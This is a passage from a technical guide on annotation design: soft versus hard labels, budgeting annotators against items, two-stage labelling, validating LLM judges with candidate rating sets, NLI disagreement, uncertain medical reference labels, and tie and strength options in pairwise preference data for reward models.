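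### When to pay for fewer people

The comparison depends on how long annotators need to take in the item. People recognise a CIFAR-10 photograph at a glance, so they spend nearly all of the 32 seconds on the form. Suppose each annotator also needs r seconds to read a text or examine a scan. Six full answers then take 6(r + 32) seconds, and 51 votes take 51(r + 1.8) seconds. The totals are equal when r is about 2.2, and the six full answers take less time when r is larger.

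But comparing with 51 votes favors full answers. In Kohli's experiments, about ten annotators per item gave most of the improvement in divergence. Six full answers take less time than ten votes only when r is above 44 seconds. A radiologist who studies a scan for five minutes is well above that threshold, and spending 30 seconds more on a fuller answer adds only a tenth to the time.

Sometimes more annotators aren't available at any price. Collins and colleagues mention medicine and criminal justice, where specialists are hard to recruit, and devices that learn to recognise the belongings of a user with a visual impairment, who may be the only annotator.

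Richer answers can replace additional annotators only if each annotator is unsure. If 60% of a population finds a remark offensive, each individual may still be certain, and asking six of them for more detail won't reveal the 60%. A share estimated from six people has a margin of error of about 39 percentage points, compared with 13 points for 51 people. For questions of opinion, the money should go toward more annotators.

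### Counting the comparisons in a label

Sucholutsky and colleagues offer a theory of how much more information a soft label contains than a hard one. They treat a label as a set of answers to questions of the form "Is x closer to y than to z?", where each answer provides at most one bit. x, y and z can be items or the centres of classes, such as a typical dog.

Take n items and k classes, with the items divided evenly. A hard label places its item closer to the chosen class than to each of the other k − 1, which gives n(k − 1) comparisons in all. The labels also place every item in a class closer to that class's centre than every item outside it. Each class has n/k items inside and n − n/k outside, so the k classes together give k × (n/k) × (n − n/k), or n²(1 − 1/k). The total is:

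hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

A soft label ranks all the classes for its item, which settles k(k − 1)/2 pairs of classes. The labels together also rank all the items for each class, which settles n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items per class. Adding these over n items and k classes gives:

soft labels: nk(k − 1)/2 + kn(n − 1)/2 = kn(k + n − 2)/2

For 100 items and 10 classes, hard labels give 900 + 9,000 = 9,900 comparisons, and soft labels give 4,500 + 49,500 = 54,000.

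In the theory, the information ratio is each count divided by the number of possible questions, because a bigger collection also has more relationships to learn. Any three of the n items and k centres give three questions, so there are 3 × (n + k)(n + k − 1)(n + k − 2)/6 possible questions, or 647,460 in this example.

| Items | Classes | Ratio, hard labels | Ratio, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
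| 10 | 10 | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.18% | 0.98% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5% | 25.1% |

With one item per class, soft labels settle about a quarter of the questions regardless of the number of classes, while the share settled by hard labels shrinks as the number of classes grows. This is the theoretical argument for using soft labels when examples are scarce.

The case for hard labels with plentiful data is less direct than the paper suggests. Both ratios eventually fall in proportion to 1/n, which the paper describes as similar behaviour, but soft labels keep an advantage of about 5.5 to 1 with ten classes. Hard labels are the better choice for large datasets only because they are cheaper. A designer also can't use the ratio to decide how many items to buy, because it falls as items are added, even though a classifier trained on 1,000 photographs will normally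 be more accurate than one trained on 100.

### Noise and price

Soft labels may contain more mistakes, so the theory multiplies each count by 1 − ε, where ε is the share of wrong comparisons. If hard labels were perfect, soft labels in the 100-item example would keep their advantage until 82% of their comparisons were wrong.

That can't be right, because the formula still counts half of a yes-or-no answer that is wrong half the time, and such an answer carries no information. The standard measure of the information in a noisy yes-or-no answer is 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε), where ε is the error rate. It falls to one half when the error rate is 11%. By that measure, the soft labels lose their advantage when about 25% of their comparisons are wrong, which is plausible for a full set of sliders. Of the 45 pairs of classes that a ten-class label ranks, 36 don't involve the top class,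 and few people have a reliable opinion on whether a cat looks more like a truck or a ship.

For the price, Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label over k classes costs k times as much as a hard one. They then choose the label type with the lowest value of:

β × cost − usefulness

The cost is n for hard labels and nk for soft ones, β is the weight the designer puts on cost, and usefulness is a function of the information ratio. If usefulness equals that ratio, soft labels in the 100-item example add 6.8 percentage points to it and cost as much as 900 extra hard labels. They are therefore worth collecting if the designer values one point at 132 hard labels or more.

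Nobody knows that exchange rate in advance, and according to the paper, its curves depend greatly on how usefulness is defined. Some patterns hold across its examples. Soft labels are about as good as hard labels, or better, when there are few items or few classes. As the numbers of items and classes grow, hard labels become the better choice if cost matters a lot, while soft labels remain better if performance matters more.

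Measured prices don't follow the k-times rule. The CIFAR-10S form asked for probabilities for at most two of ten classes and cost 18 times as much as a vote. In the study by Chung and colleagues, ticking plausible labels from a list of five cost 1.3 times as much as picking one. The theory paper recommends measuring prices and error rates in a pilot, and the theory is more useful with those figures than with the assumed ones.

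### Why a few classes are usually enough

By the same count, long labels are an inefficient use of the budget. With ten classes, naming the most likely one settles nine comparisons for that item, because it beats each of the others. Naming the second settles eight more, the third seven and the fourth six. Four classes therefore settle 30 of the 45 comparisons, and if each class takes the same effort to add, naming four takes 40% of the effort of naming all ten. The last few classes add almost nothing, and people rank them least reliably.

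Sucholutsky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with simulated data, using between 3 and 90 items and classes. They gradually reduced the number of values kept per item and found that far fewer than k were generally enough to match full soft labels. Keeping each item's own most likely classes worked better than using one short list for every item. Labels over a few classes often balanced cost and performance much better than either hard labels or full soft ones. This is consistent with the slider experiment described earlier, where two to four classes worked better than ten.

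The count assumes that every comparison is equally useful, although many follow from others, and that each class forms a single cluster. The paper calls it a kind of lower bound because it ignores what a model can infer from the images. It also doesn't account for a second annotator, so it can't be used to decide whether to spend the next payment on a repeat label or a new item.

### More labels per item or more items

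Cheng and colleagues study that choice for training, in a simplified setting with two classes, a linear classifier and m labels for each of n items. They calculate how much the direction of the learned boundary, which determines its accuracy, would vary between datasets.

If the training method uses every label and correctly describes how annotators answer, the variance falls in proportion to 1/(nm), so labeling an old item a second time helps as much as labeling a new one. With majority votes, the variance falls only as 1/(n√m), because a vote among many people is predictable for most items. Only items close to the boundary, about a 1/√m share of the total, still give information about where it lies.

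Once the total number of labels, N, is fixed, these rates can guide how to divide the budget. With m labels on each item, the number of items is n = N/m, and the variance behaves as follows.

| Training method | Annotator model is right | Annotator model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every label kept | 1/N | Up to m/N |
| Majority vote | √m/N | √m/N |

In this theory, repeat labels are never better than labels on new items. If N is 9,000, putting nine labels on each of 1,000 items, instead of one on each of 9,000, roughly triples the variance under majority voting. If the method keeps every label, the repeats make no difference when the annotator model is right, but can raise the variance up to ninefold when it is wrong.

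Repeat labels can also damage calibration if the designer reduces them to a majority. The model then learns how often the majority is right rather than how often one person is, and its scores grow in proportion to √m, where m is the number of annotators per item. Quadrupling m doubles the scores, which turns a prediction of 70% into one of 84%. Cheng and colleagues prove that a designer cannot recover the right scale from majority votes alone without knowing how many people voted and how their answers depend on the item. A designer with several votes per item should therefore keep them separate or average them.

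The theory treats new items as free, but they rarely are. Someone has to find a suitable scan, remove the patient's name and check the file. When online marketplaces make imperfect labels cheap, this preparation can cost considerably more than the labelling, as *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) points out. The earlier, shorter version of that paper, *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), reports that once preparation costs anything, even labelling every item several times can give a considerable advantage.

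If preparing an item costs as much as ten labels, an item with one label costs as much as 11 labels, and an item with three costs as much as 13. On a fixed budget, tripling the labels per item therefore reduces the number of items by only 15%. When annotators are each wrong 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, a majority vote of three removes nearly half of the errors. If items were free to prepare, the same improvement would reduce the number of items by two thirds.

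### Learning how people disagree

Repeat labels matter more when the aim is to describe the disagreement itself. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, used 1,514 inference items from ChaosNLI with 100 labels each. They assumed that every item has one true class and estimated how often annotators choose each answer for each true class. When the true class was "contradiction", they estimated that annotators chose it 66% of the time and "neutral" 31%.

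Using these rates, the model can give an item a different label from the one most annotators chose. It labels an item with 60 votes for neutral and 40 for contradiction as a contradiction, because truly neutral items rarely get that many contradiction votes. The model reclassified about 17% of the items whose majority answer was "neutral".

Gruber and colleagues then redrew smaller datasets 50 times each and checked whether the borders between the classes stayed in the same place.

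| Items | Labels per item | Total labels | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | Quite variable, but close to the full-data borders on average |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | Unstable |
| 250 | 100 | 25,000 | Stable |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 | Quite stable |

Collecting many labels on a few items worked better with a budget of 5,000 labels, but the choice made much less difference with 25,000. The paper recommends more labels per item. Its results support this mainly for small budgets, and only for estimating how people answer, because the team didn't train a classifier. Fifty sentence pairs may be enough to show that people confuse contradiction with neutral, but they are far too few to train a model to recognise either.

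### How many annotators a test set needs

In testing, the designer usually wants to know which of two models is better. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice with budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels and between 1 and 500 annotators per item. Model A drew its answers from the same probabilities as the simulated people, and model B drew from those probabilities mixed with noise. The team fitted the simulation to five sets of real labels and looked for the smallest budget that showed a statistically significant difference. These are the results when noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities:

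| Source of labels | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: annotators per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets, point of view on a job | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets, changes of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

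One or two annotators per item were best for accuracy against the majority vote in four of the five cases, but the best number for total variation distance was between 40 and 240. From these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for measuring accuracy and more annotators for measuring the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 labels should be enough if the split is right. They also say that the usual one to five annotators are often insufficient, which the accuracy results contradict.

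The large numbers of annotators are questionable, partly because they leave so few items. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per item cover a single tweet. The simulation can work with one tweet because it draws every item from the same simple distribution, but a real test set of eight comments would miss most kinds of toxicity. The tweets also had only five annotators each, so 240 is an extrapolation.

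Another set of simulations, based on the toxic comments, shows how little the extra annotators may bring. Each row uses 2,500 labels.

| Annotators per item | Items | Model A scores better on accuracy | Model A scores better on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 78% or less |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Accuracy gets worse as the budget shifts from items to annotators, partly because a majority vote hides model B's noise and partly because ties are common with few items. For total variation, 250 annotators are barely better than one. On the real datasets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight annotators, which conflicts with the other results.

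The simulation also draws as many random answers per item from each model as there are annotators, so adding annotators makes the estimates of the models' probabilities more precise. A real classifier outputs its probabilities directly, which Pandita and colleagues acknowledge they did not simulate. Some of the apparent need for annotators may therefore disappear in practice.

However, the study treats each answer as if it came from a new person. Real annotators label many items, so one lenient person affects the whole test set. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this and finds that tests need larger budgets. For one measure of error, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

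### Why training and testing call for different splits

When a model trains on many similar items, mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out. New items also add cases the model has not seen. Unless items are expensive, a designer should therefore buy many of them and collect a few labels for each.

With some test scores, the errors caused by having few votes per item don't cancel across items. Suppose 70% of people would choose A, and a model predicts exactly that. With five votes per item, the model's average total variation distance from the vote shares is 0.17, although its true distance is zero. With 50 votes, it is about 0.05. Adding items without adding votes per item only makes the estimate of the 0.17 more precise.

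The Brier score avoids this problem, so the designer can choose the number of annotators, K, by cost. Let the difference between two models vary across items with variance V, and let a single vote add noise with variance W. If preparing an item costs c times as much as one label, the most precise comparison for the money uses:

K = √(c × W/V)

If c is 9 and the two variances are equal, K is 3. If items are free, K should be as low as possible. The formula assumes independent annotators, so a test set that relies on a small group needs more annotators. The formula also applies only to comparing models. A designer who wants to publish the share of people who find each remark offensive needs dozens of votes on every remark.

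### A two-stage plan for 10,000 items

So far, every item has received the same treatment, but clear items don't need it. A two-stage plan collects a cheap label for everything and saves the expensive answers for doubtful items. Here it is for 10,000 photographs in ten classes, with these assumptions:

- 3,000 of the photographs are doubtful, in line with CIFAR-10H, where about 30% of the images held most of the uncertainty.
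- In the first stage, two annotators each pick a class and can tick "unsure". This takes 3 seconds per answer.
- A photograph goes to the second stage if the two answers differ or either annotator ticks the box. This catches 80% of the doubtful photographs and 5% of the clear ones.
- In the second stage, three new annotators give full answers at 32 seconds each.

The first stage takes 60,000 seconds, or 17 hours. It sends on 2,400 doubtful photographs and 350 clear ones. Full answers for those 2,750 take 264,000 seconds, or 73 hours. The total is 90 hours, which costs $810 at $9 an hour.

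The next table compares this plan with three others. The last column assumes every annotator needs an extra minute to read the item, as with a long text.

| Plan | Hours, photographs | Hours, slow items |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, three full answers on doubtful items | 90 | 561 |
| Two stages, ten more votes on doubtful items | 30 | 822 |
| Ten votes on every item | 50 | 1,717 |
| Three full answers on every item | 267 | 767 |

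For photographs, full answers are poor value even in the second stage, because ten more plain votes cost a third as much in total as three full answers. For items that are slow to judge, the three full answers cost less. This comparison assumes that three full answers are about as useful as ten votes, which Collins and colleagues did not test directly.

The 80% is the least certain assumption. If people split 60/40 on a photograph, two votes differ only 48% of the time, and if they split 80/20, only 32%. To catch 80% of the 60/40 cases, each annotator would have to tick "unsure" on nearly four in ten of them, and people who are confidently wrong won't tick it at all.

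The designer should therefore audit the photographs that the first stage passed as clear. Under these assumptions, 600 of those 7,250 are doubtful, or about 8%. Collecting three full answers on each of 200 photographs drawn at random from the 7,250 takes just over five hours and estimates that share to within about four percentage points. The designer can also use the audit to improve the remaining labels. If annotators give "dog" an average probability of 3% on the audited photographs labelled "cat", the designer can assign the same 3% to every other photograph in the group with that label. The test set should be a separate random sample from all 10,000 photographs, because a test set of doubtful items would misrepresent how the model performs in use.

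Sucholutsky and colleagues ran the closest test of such a plan. They combined the full CIFAR-10S answers for 1,000 mostly ambiguous images with hard labels for the other 9,000. In the earlier test with 80 training images per class, this mix did almost as well as CIFAR-10H. At the measured speeds, the mixed labels would take about 58 hours to collect and the CIFAR-10H votes about 255, but heavy label smoothing came close to both without extra annotation. The ambiguous images in CIFAR-10S were also chosen using the existing 51 votes per image, which someone starting a new dataset would not have.

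Other evidence supports adding labels selectively, though not this particular selection rule. *Get Another Label?* reports that relabelling a carefully chosen set of items is generally better than relabelling everything, and it selects the items by combining several measures of uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhang, Gong and Choi in which giving some examples more annotations than others improved accuracy within a fixed budget. Collins and colleagues leave to future work the problem of finding the images that most need rich answers.

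A designer can test the rule on the first 1,000 photographs, which take about nine hours to put through both stages. If the audit shows that the first stage misses too many doubtful items, adding a third quick vote helps, since three votes disagree on 72% of 60/40 cases. If instead the first stage flags most of the photographs, it selects little, and the designer can give every item the same treatment.

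## Labelling when several answers are acceptable

Pilots with known answers, accuracy bonuses and calibration checks all need items with a single, known right answer. Some questions have no single right answer. For example, careful people may accept both yes and no when asked whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. Other questions have a right answer that nobody will learn, such as the cause of a rash that no doctor biopsies. In both cases, the designer has to decide what the labels should represent before deciding how much detail to ask for.

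### Rating the replies of AI systems

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to rate another's replies, because human raters are slow and expensive. To check a judge, they usually ask several people to pick one rating for each reply, take the majority rating, and count how often the judge agrees with it.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forced choice makes the validation of LLM judges unreliable. Under forced choice, raters who accept both Yes and No have to pick one. The alternative is to let raters select every rating they find reasonable, which gives a candidate set (the paper calls it a response set).

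Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot in general reveal which sets of answers raters find acceptable, even if the designer knows how raters choose between acceptable answers. Suppose raters who accept both answers pick Yes half of the time. Each of these three groups then gives 60% Yes and 40% No under forced choice.

| Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Find Yes reasonable | Find No reasonable |
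|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Each option's share of the forced choices gives one equation, while each possible set of acceptable options adds an unknown. Two options allow three sets, and three options allow seven. In the example, if one rater moves from "only Yes" to "both" and another moves from "only No" to "both", the expected forced choices stay the same, so adding raters would not reveal the change.

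Adding a "Maybe" option solves the problem if the instructions tell everyone to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Each set of acceptable answers then has its own option. Without that instruction, some people will use "Maybe" to mean that they don't know.

Forced choice hides which other labels a rater finds reasonable, and this matters when someone acts on the ratings. Suppose a website hides a comment if at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable description. When raters must pick one label, 30% pick "toxic", and 30% of the others would have included it if they could select every reasonable label. The share who find it reasonable is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%, so the website should hide the comment, but it would leave the comment up if it counted only the forced choices.

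A judge that accepts exactly the same ratings as people can still look poor if it breaks ties differently, picking another of those ratings when forced to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues studied this with 50 simulated judges and 100 items. All the measures of agreement led to good choices of judge when the task had an answer option for every set of acceptable ratings, or when people and judges tended to break ties in the same direction. When they broke ties in opposite directions, counting matches with the majority led to poor choices. With an option for every set, one rating per item worked as well as three without it.

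The team then tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real tasks, including toxicity, factual accuracy and the fluency of summaries. Judges picked using the standard check performed up to 31% worse in use than those picked using candidate sets. In an example from Guerdan's code repository for the study, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth when the judges were compared with forced choices.

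The problem doesn't arise on every task. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the same judge did best on both the standard check and the intended use for one set of inference items. For the fluency of summaries, selecting a judge by one measure based on forced choices led to GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. These models are now old, so their ranking is of little practical use, but newer models may also break ties differently from people.

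The main weakness of the study is that no human rater gave a candidate set. The team had only forced choices from people, so it assumed a probability that someone who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. It varied this probability over the range it had measured in the language-model judges (0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task). The results therefore show only how much harm forced choice could do if people resemble the models in this respect. For the toxicity task, the team also selected comments for low agreement among raters, so the effect on ordinary comments is probably smaller.

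A designer can measure the missing probability by asking some raters for both a forced choice and a set of acceptable ratings. In the study, 100 to 200 such pairs were enough to correct the other forced choices and pick judges almost as well as with complete sets. The corrected comparison is the squared difference, for each rating, between the share of people who accept it and the judge's share.

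If only forced choices are available, it is better to compare the full distribution of answers than the majority answers, but the advice on how to compare them is inconsistent. The main text of one version recommends the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's. According to a caption in its appendix, this direction performs poorly and the reverse performs well. The code repository recommends the symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. Until someone resolves this, collecting the extra pairs is the safer option.

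### Sentences with more than one reading

Researchers have studied legitimate disagreement most closely in natural language inference, where they have tried three remedies: more annotators, probabilities and written reasons.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took the first approach in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They built ChaosNLI, the collection that Kohli, Dogah and others later used, by gathering 100 forced choices for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds were items from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

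With so many votes, the majority label differed from the original on 25% of the chosen SNLI items and 32% of the chosen MNLI items. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators must decide whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral". In another, annotators must decide whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50 between "entailment" and "neutral".

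Five votes were too few for the headphones item, but the number of votes does not explain the split over the parachute. Under the instructions, unsure annotators had to choose the best category anyway, so some who voted on the parachute may have found both answers reasonable.

Nie and colleagues also had to remove careless workers without punishing honest disagreement, so they tested workers only on items where more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Workers had to get five such items right before starting, and about 40% failed. Later, one item in ten was a hidden test, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% had to stop. The method works for any task that has some clear items, even if most of the others have no right answer.

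Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, changed the question instead. Annotators used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Two or three people rated each of 61,597 items from SNLI, and the team averaged their answers. The results show how much the "neutral" category can contain. Given that a man is singing into a microphone, these statements are all "neutral" in SNLI:

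| Statement | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A man is performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

A probability suits these statements because the annotators are unsure about facts that the first sentence leaves out, but it does not suit a sentence that can be read in two ways. If one annotator's reading makes the statement certain and another's rules it out, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is 50%.

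The exact values also depend on the slider, which had 10,000 steps and gave finer control near 0% and 100%. Chen and colleagues used pilot tests to tune the conversion from steps to probabilities, with different settings for the two halves of the scale. When three new annotators rated each item, their averages correlated at only 0.70 with the first group's, so the human standard is fairly noisy. The best model came close to that standard, at 0.68 on the same items.

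Probabilities can also be a poor replacement for categories. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) finds that these ratings match the original SNLI votes poorly and cites three studies in which training on the ratings appeared to harm later performance. Annotators answer a different question in each format, so the poor match is not necessarily a fault, but it is a good reason not to mix the two. Annotators should choose categories if the finished model must output them.

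Neither more votes nor probabilities can separate a legitimate minority answer from a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, to give one or more labels for each of 500 ChaosNLI items and write a sentence justifying each label. At least a month later, the annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and decided whether each reason made sense. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own reason for it.

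| Label | Given at first | Still accepted by someone who gave it | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 210 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 380 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 159 | 25% |
| All | 878 | 749 | 15% |

The table counts each label once per item, however many people gave it. Items still averaged 1.5 labels after the errors were removed, so most of the variation was not carelessness by this standard. Keeping only the majority label would discard many answers that people stood by, but training on every vote would include some that the people who gave them had rejected.

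The standard is open to dispute. In one item, annotators read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and judged whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" and later rejected that answer, so it counts as an error, but two of the other three accepted the reason given for it. The annotator may have made a mistake at first, or had a defensible view and changed it after reading the others' reasons. If the study had instead kept only labels with a reason that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, it would have kept 642 labels, or about 1.3 per item.

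Collecting reasons with this method takes about as much work as collecting 100 votes per item. The four annotators each spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, a combined total of roughly 20 minutes per item. At the median speed for MNLI items in ChaosNLI, 100 votes on one item take about 22 minutes. Reasons are better for finding out which answers are defensible, and votes are better for measuring how common each answer is.

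A cheaper check is to show the same item to the same annotator twice, without the reasons. Different answers on different days suggest a momentary lapse, but a stable answer can still be wrong. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. Only reasons or outside knowledge can expose this kind of mistake. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can write and check the reasons, which would make the fuller method much cheaper if their judgements proved reliable.

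### Diagnoses that nobody can confirm

Doctors often express doubt as a differential diagnosis, a short list of conditions that could explain what they see. A dermatologist who lists eczema and psoriasis usually means that the patient has one of them and she isn't sure which, whereas a rater who accepts two descriptions of a comment considers both acceptable.

For *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), three dermatologists from a pool of 14 examined each case separately and listed up to three diagnoses. A voting procedure combined their lists into a reference. The combined lists had a reproducibility score of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for individual dermatologists' lists. Since 0.73 is still well below 1, another panel would often have produced a different reference, which would have changed a model's measured accuracy.

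An unreliable reference also makes good and mediocre diagnosticians look alike. Suppose a case has two possible diagnoses, an expert is right 90% of the time, and a model is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent of the reference's errors, they agree with it this often:

| Reference is right | Expert's measured accuracy | Model's measured accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
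| 80% | 74% | 62% | 12 points |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same argument more generally. Experts can almost never score highly unless the reference answers are fairly certain. When the answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone answering at random.

Real results partly fit this pattern. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, report how often an AI system and dermatologists each included the reference diagnosis in their top three. They group the cases by how much the panel that set the reference diagnosis agreed.

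| Panel of three | AI, larger dataset | Dermatologists, larger dataset | AI, smaller dataset | Dermatologists, smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 72.9% |

In the larger dataset, dermatologists were 10 points ahead of the AI on cases where the panel was unanimous and about level with it on disputed cases. The AI would therefore appear to match the doctors on a test made up mostly of disputed cases, but not on a test of clear ones. In the smaller dataset, the gap also narrowed on disputed cases, but the dermatologists stayed 11 points ahead. Disputed cases are probably harder to diagnose as well as harder to score, and these figures can't separate the two effects. Reporting accuracy at each level of agreement at least keeps the result from depending on the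 mix of cases.

A designer can also score a model against the whole combined list. If the panel's top diagnosis has a well-calibrated average weight of 60%, a model that always names it scores 100% against the top diagnosis but only 60% against the list.

These calculations need each doctor's answers, which datasets don't always preserve. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used SCIN, a collection of patients' own photographs. Three dermatologists had diagnosed each case, but the published version merged their diagnoses into a single list without recording who gave which. The researchers tried to work out where one doctor's answers ended and the next doctor's began, and their final test used only 78 of 318 suitable cases.

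Those 78 cases had more diagnoses and lower confidence than the ones left out, probably because longer lists are easier to divide among the doctors. If three doctors each gave at most three diagnoses, a list of nine can only split three, three and three, while a list of five can split in several ways. The test therefore contained too many doubtful cases, which storing one extra column of data would have prevented.

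### Comparing two replies

To train an AI assistant, developers often show annotators two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

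Here d is A's score minus B's. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. If an annotator must choose and picks A, the training target is 100%, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart, as it does with any hard label.

The errors do not cancel out if people break ties consistently. Suppose 40% of pairs are ties, and annotators who must choose pick the longer reply in 80% of them. In the other 60% of pairs, the longer reply is better half of the time. The longer reply then wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% of all comparisons. A reward model that used only length would learn to give longer replies about 0.5 extra points, although length has no value in this example. If annotators could mark ties and each tie counted as half a win for both replies, longer replies would win 50% of the time and get no extra points.

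Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined tie option to such comparisons. The designer can also ask annotators how much better one reply is than the other. This table shows one way to convert the answers into training targets.

| Annotator's answer | Target for A | Score difference that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A, under forced choice | 100% | No limit |
| A is much better | 95% | 2.9 |
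| A is slightly better | 65% | 0.6 |
| Equally good | 50% | 0 |
| Can't tell | None | None |

Annotators need separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell". Suppose two replies recommend different doses of a medicine, and the annotator doesn't know which is correct. A target of 50% would train the reward model to score the right dose and the wrong one the same. The pair should either go to someone who can check the doses or stay out of the training data. But if the replies differ only in wording and the annotator likes both equally, 50% is the right target.

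The strength of a preference is also different from confidence in it. An annotator may be certain that A is slightly better because it has one fewer spelling mistake, and everyone else may agree. A target of 65% for "slightly better" would then be too low, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts how often people prefer A, not by how much. The designer can choose targets by giving some pairs to a second annotator. If the second annotator prefers the same one in 65% of the pairs that the first rated "slightly better", 65% is a reasonable target.

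Some reward models instead keep the target at 100% and subtract a margin from d, the score difference, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. When d is 1, the push to separate the replies further is 0.27 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 2. A margin makes sense if the scores should reflect how much better a reply is. It is less suitable if the model's probabilities should match how people vote, because it makes the model exaggerate agreement.

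To test whether the extra detail helps, a designer can collect the detailed answers once and train three reward models on them. One uses only the preferred reply, another adds ties, and a third also uses strength of preference. A smaller group of annotators should be made to choose a reply in each tied pair, so that the first model has realistic labels. The test should report tied pairs separately, because these forced choices may be close to random. If 30% of the test pairs are ties labelled at random, a model that is right on 90% of the others will score about 78% overall, and the overall score will understate any improvement on the clear pairs.

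### Ties as a way to avoid thinking

A common objection to these formats is that annotators will use them to avoid hard judgements. Marking a tie takes one click, while finding a subtle error in a long reply may take minutes. If many annotators do this, the data will contain ties that more effort would have resolved, and the reward model will learn to ignore the differences that matter most.

In the code repository, Guerdan responds to a similar objection, about raters who always select several options, by arguing that forcing one choice hides the uncertainty without removing it. That is true when a rater really can't choose between the options, but it doesn't address raters who would have found a difference if the form had required a single choice.

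According to the repository, even hasty candidate sets are also good enough for choosing a judge, because the ranking of judges barely changed in simulations with rater errors. However, the judges in those simulations differed from people at random, in ways unrelated to the raters' errors. In the same simulations, rater errors distorted estimates of how common a property is more when the errors favoured one answer. Ticking every option is an error of this kind. Suppose 45% of careful raters consider a comment toxic, and one rater in ten ticks both "toxic" and "not toxic" every time. The measured share is 0.9 × 45% + 10% = 50.5%, so a rule that hides comments at 50% would hide this one.

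The available evidence suggests that annotators do not often select several answers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let annotators on an inference task give as many labels as they wanted, and those who gave any label gave about 1.2 on average. The crowd workers who labelled PLCIFAR10 ticked about 1.4 classes on average, although they could tick six. But the inference annotators had to write a reason for every label, so each extra label meant more work, whereas calling a tie between two replies usually means less work.

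The inference annotators chose "I don't know" more often, in 331 of 2,000 judgements (about 17%). When they later judged whether specific reasons made sense, they chose it only 2% of the time. This suggests that people can give a definite answer more often when the question is narrower, but because the two questions differ, it doesn't prove that the annotators had been avoiding hard decisions. A designer could ask which reply has fewer factual errors and which follows the request more closely, instead of asking which is better overall.

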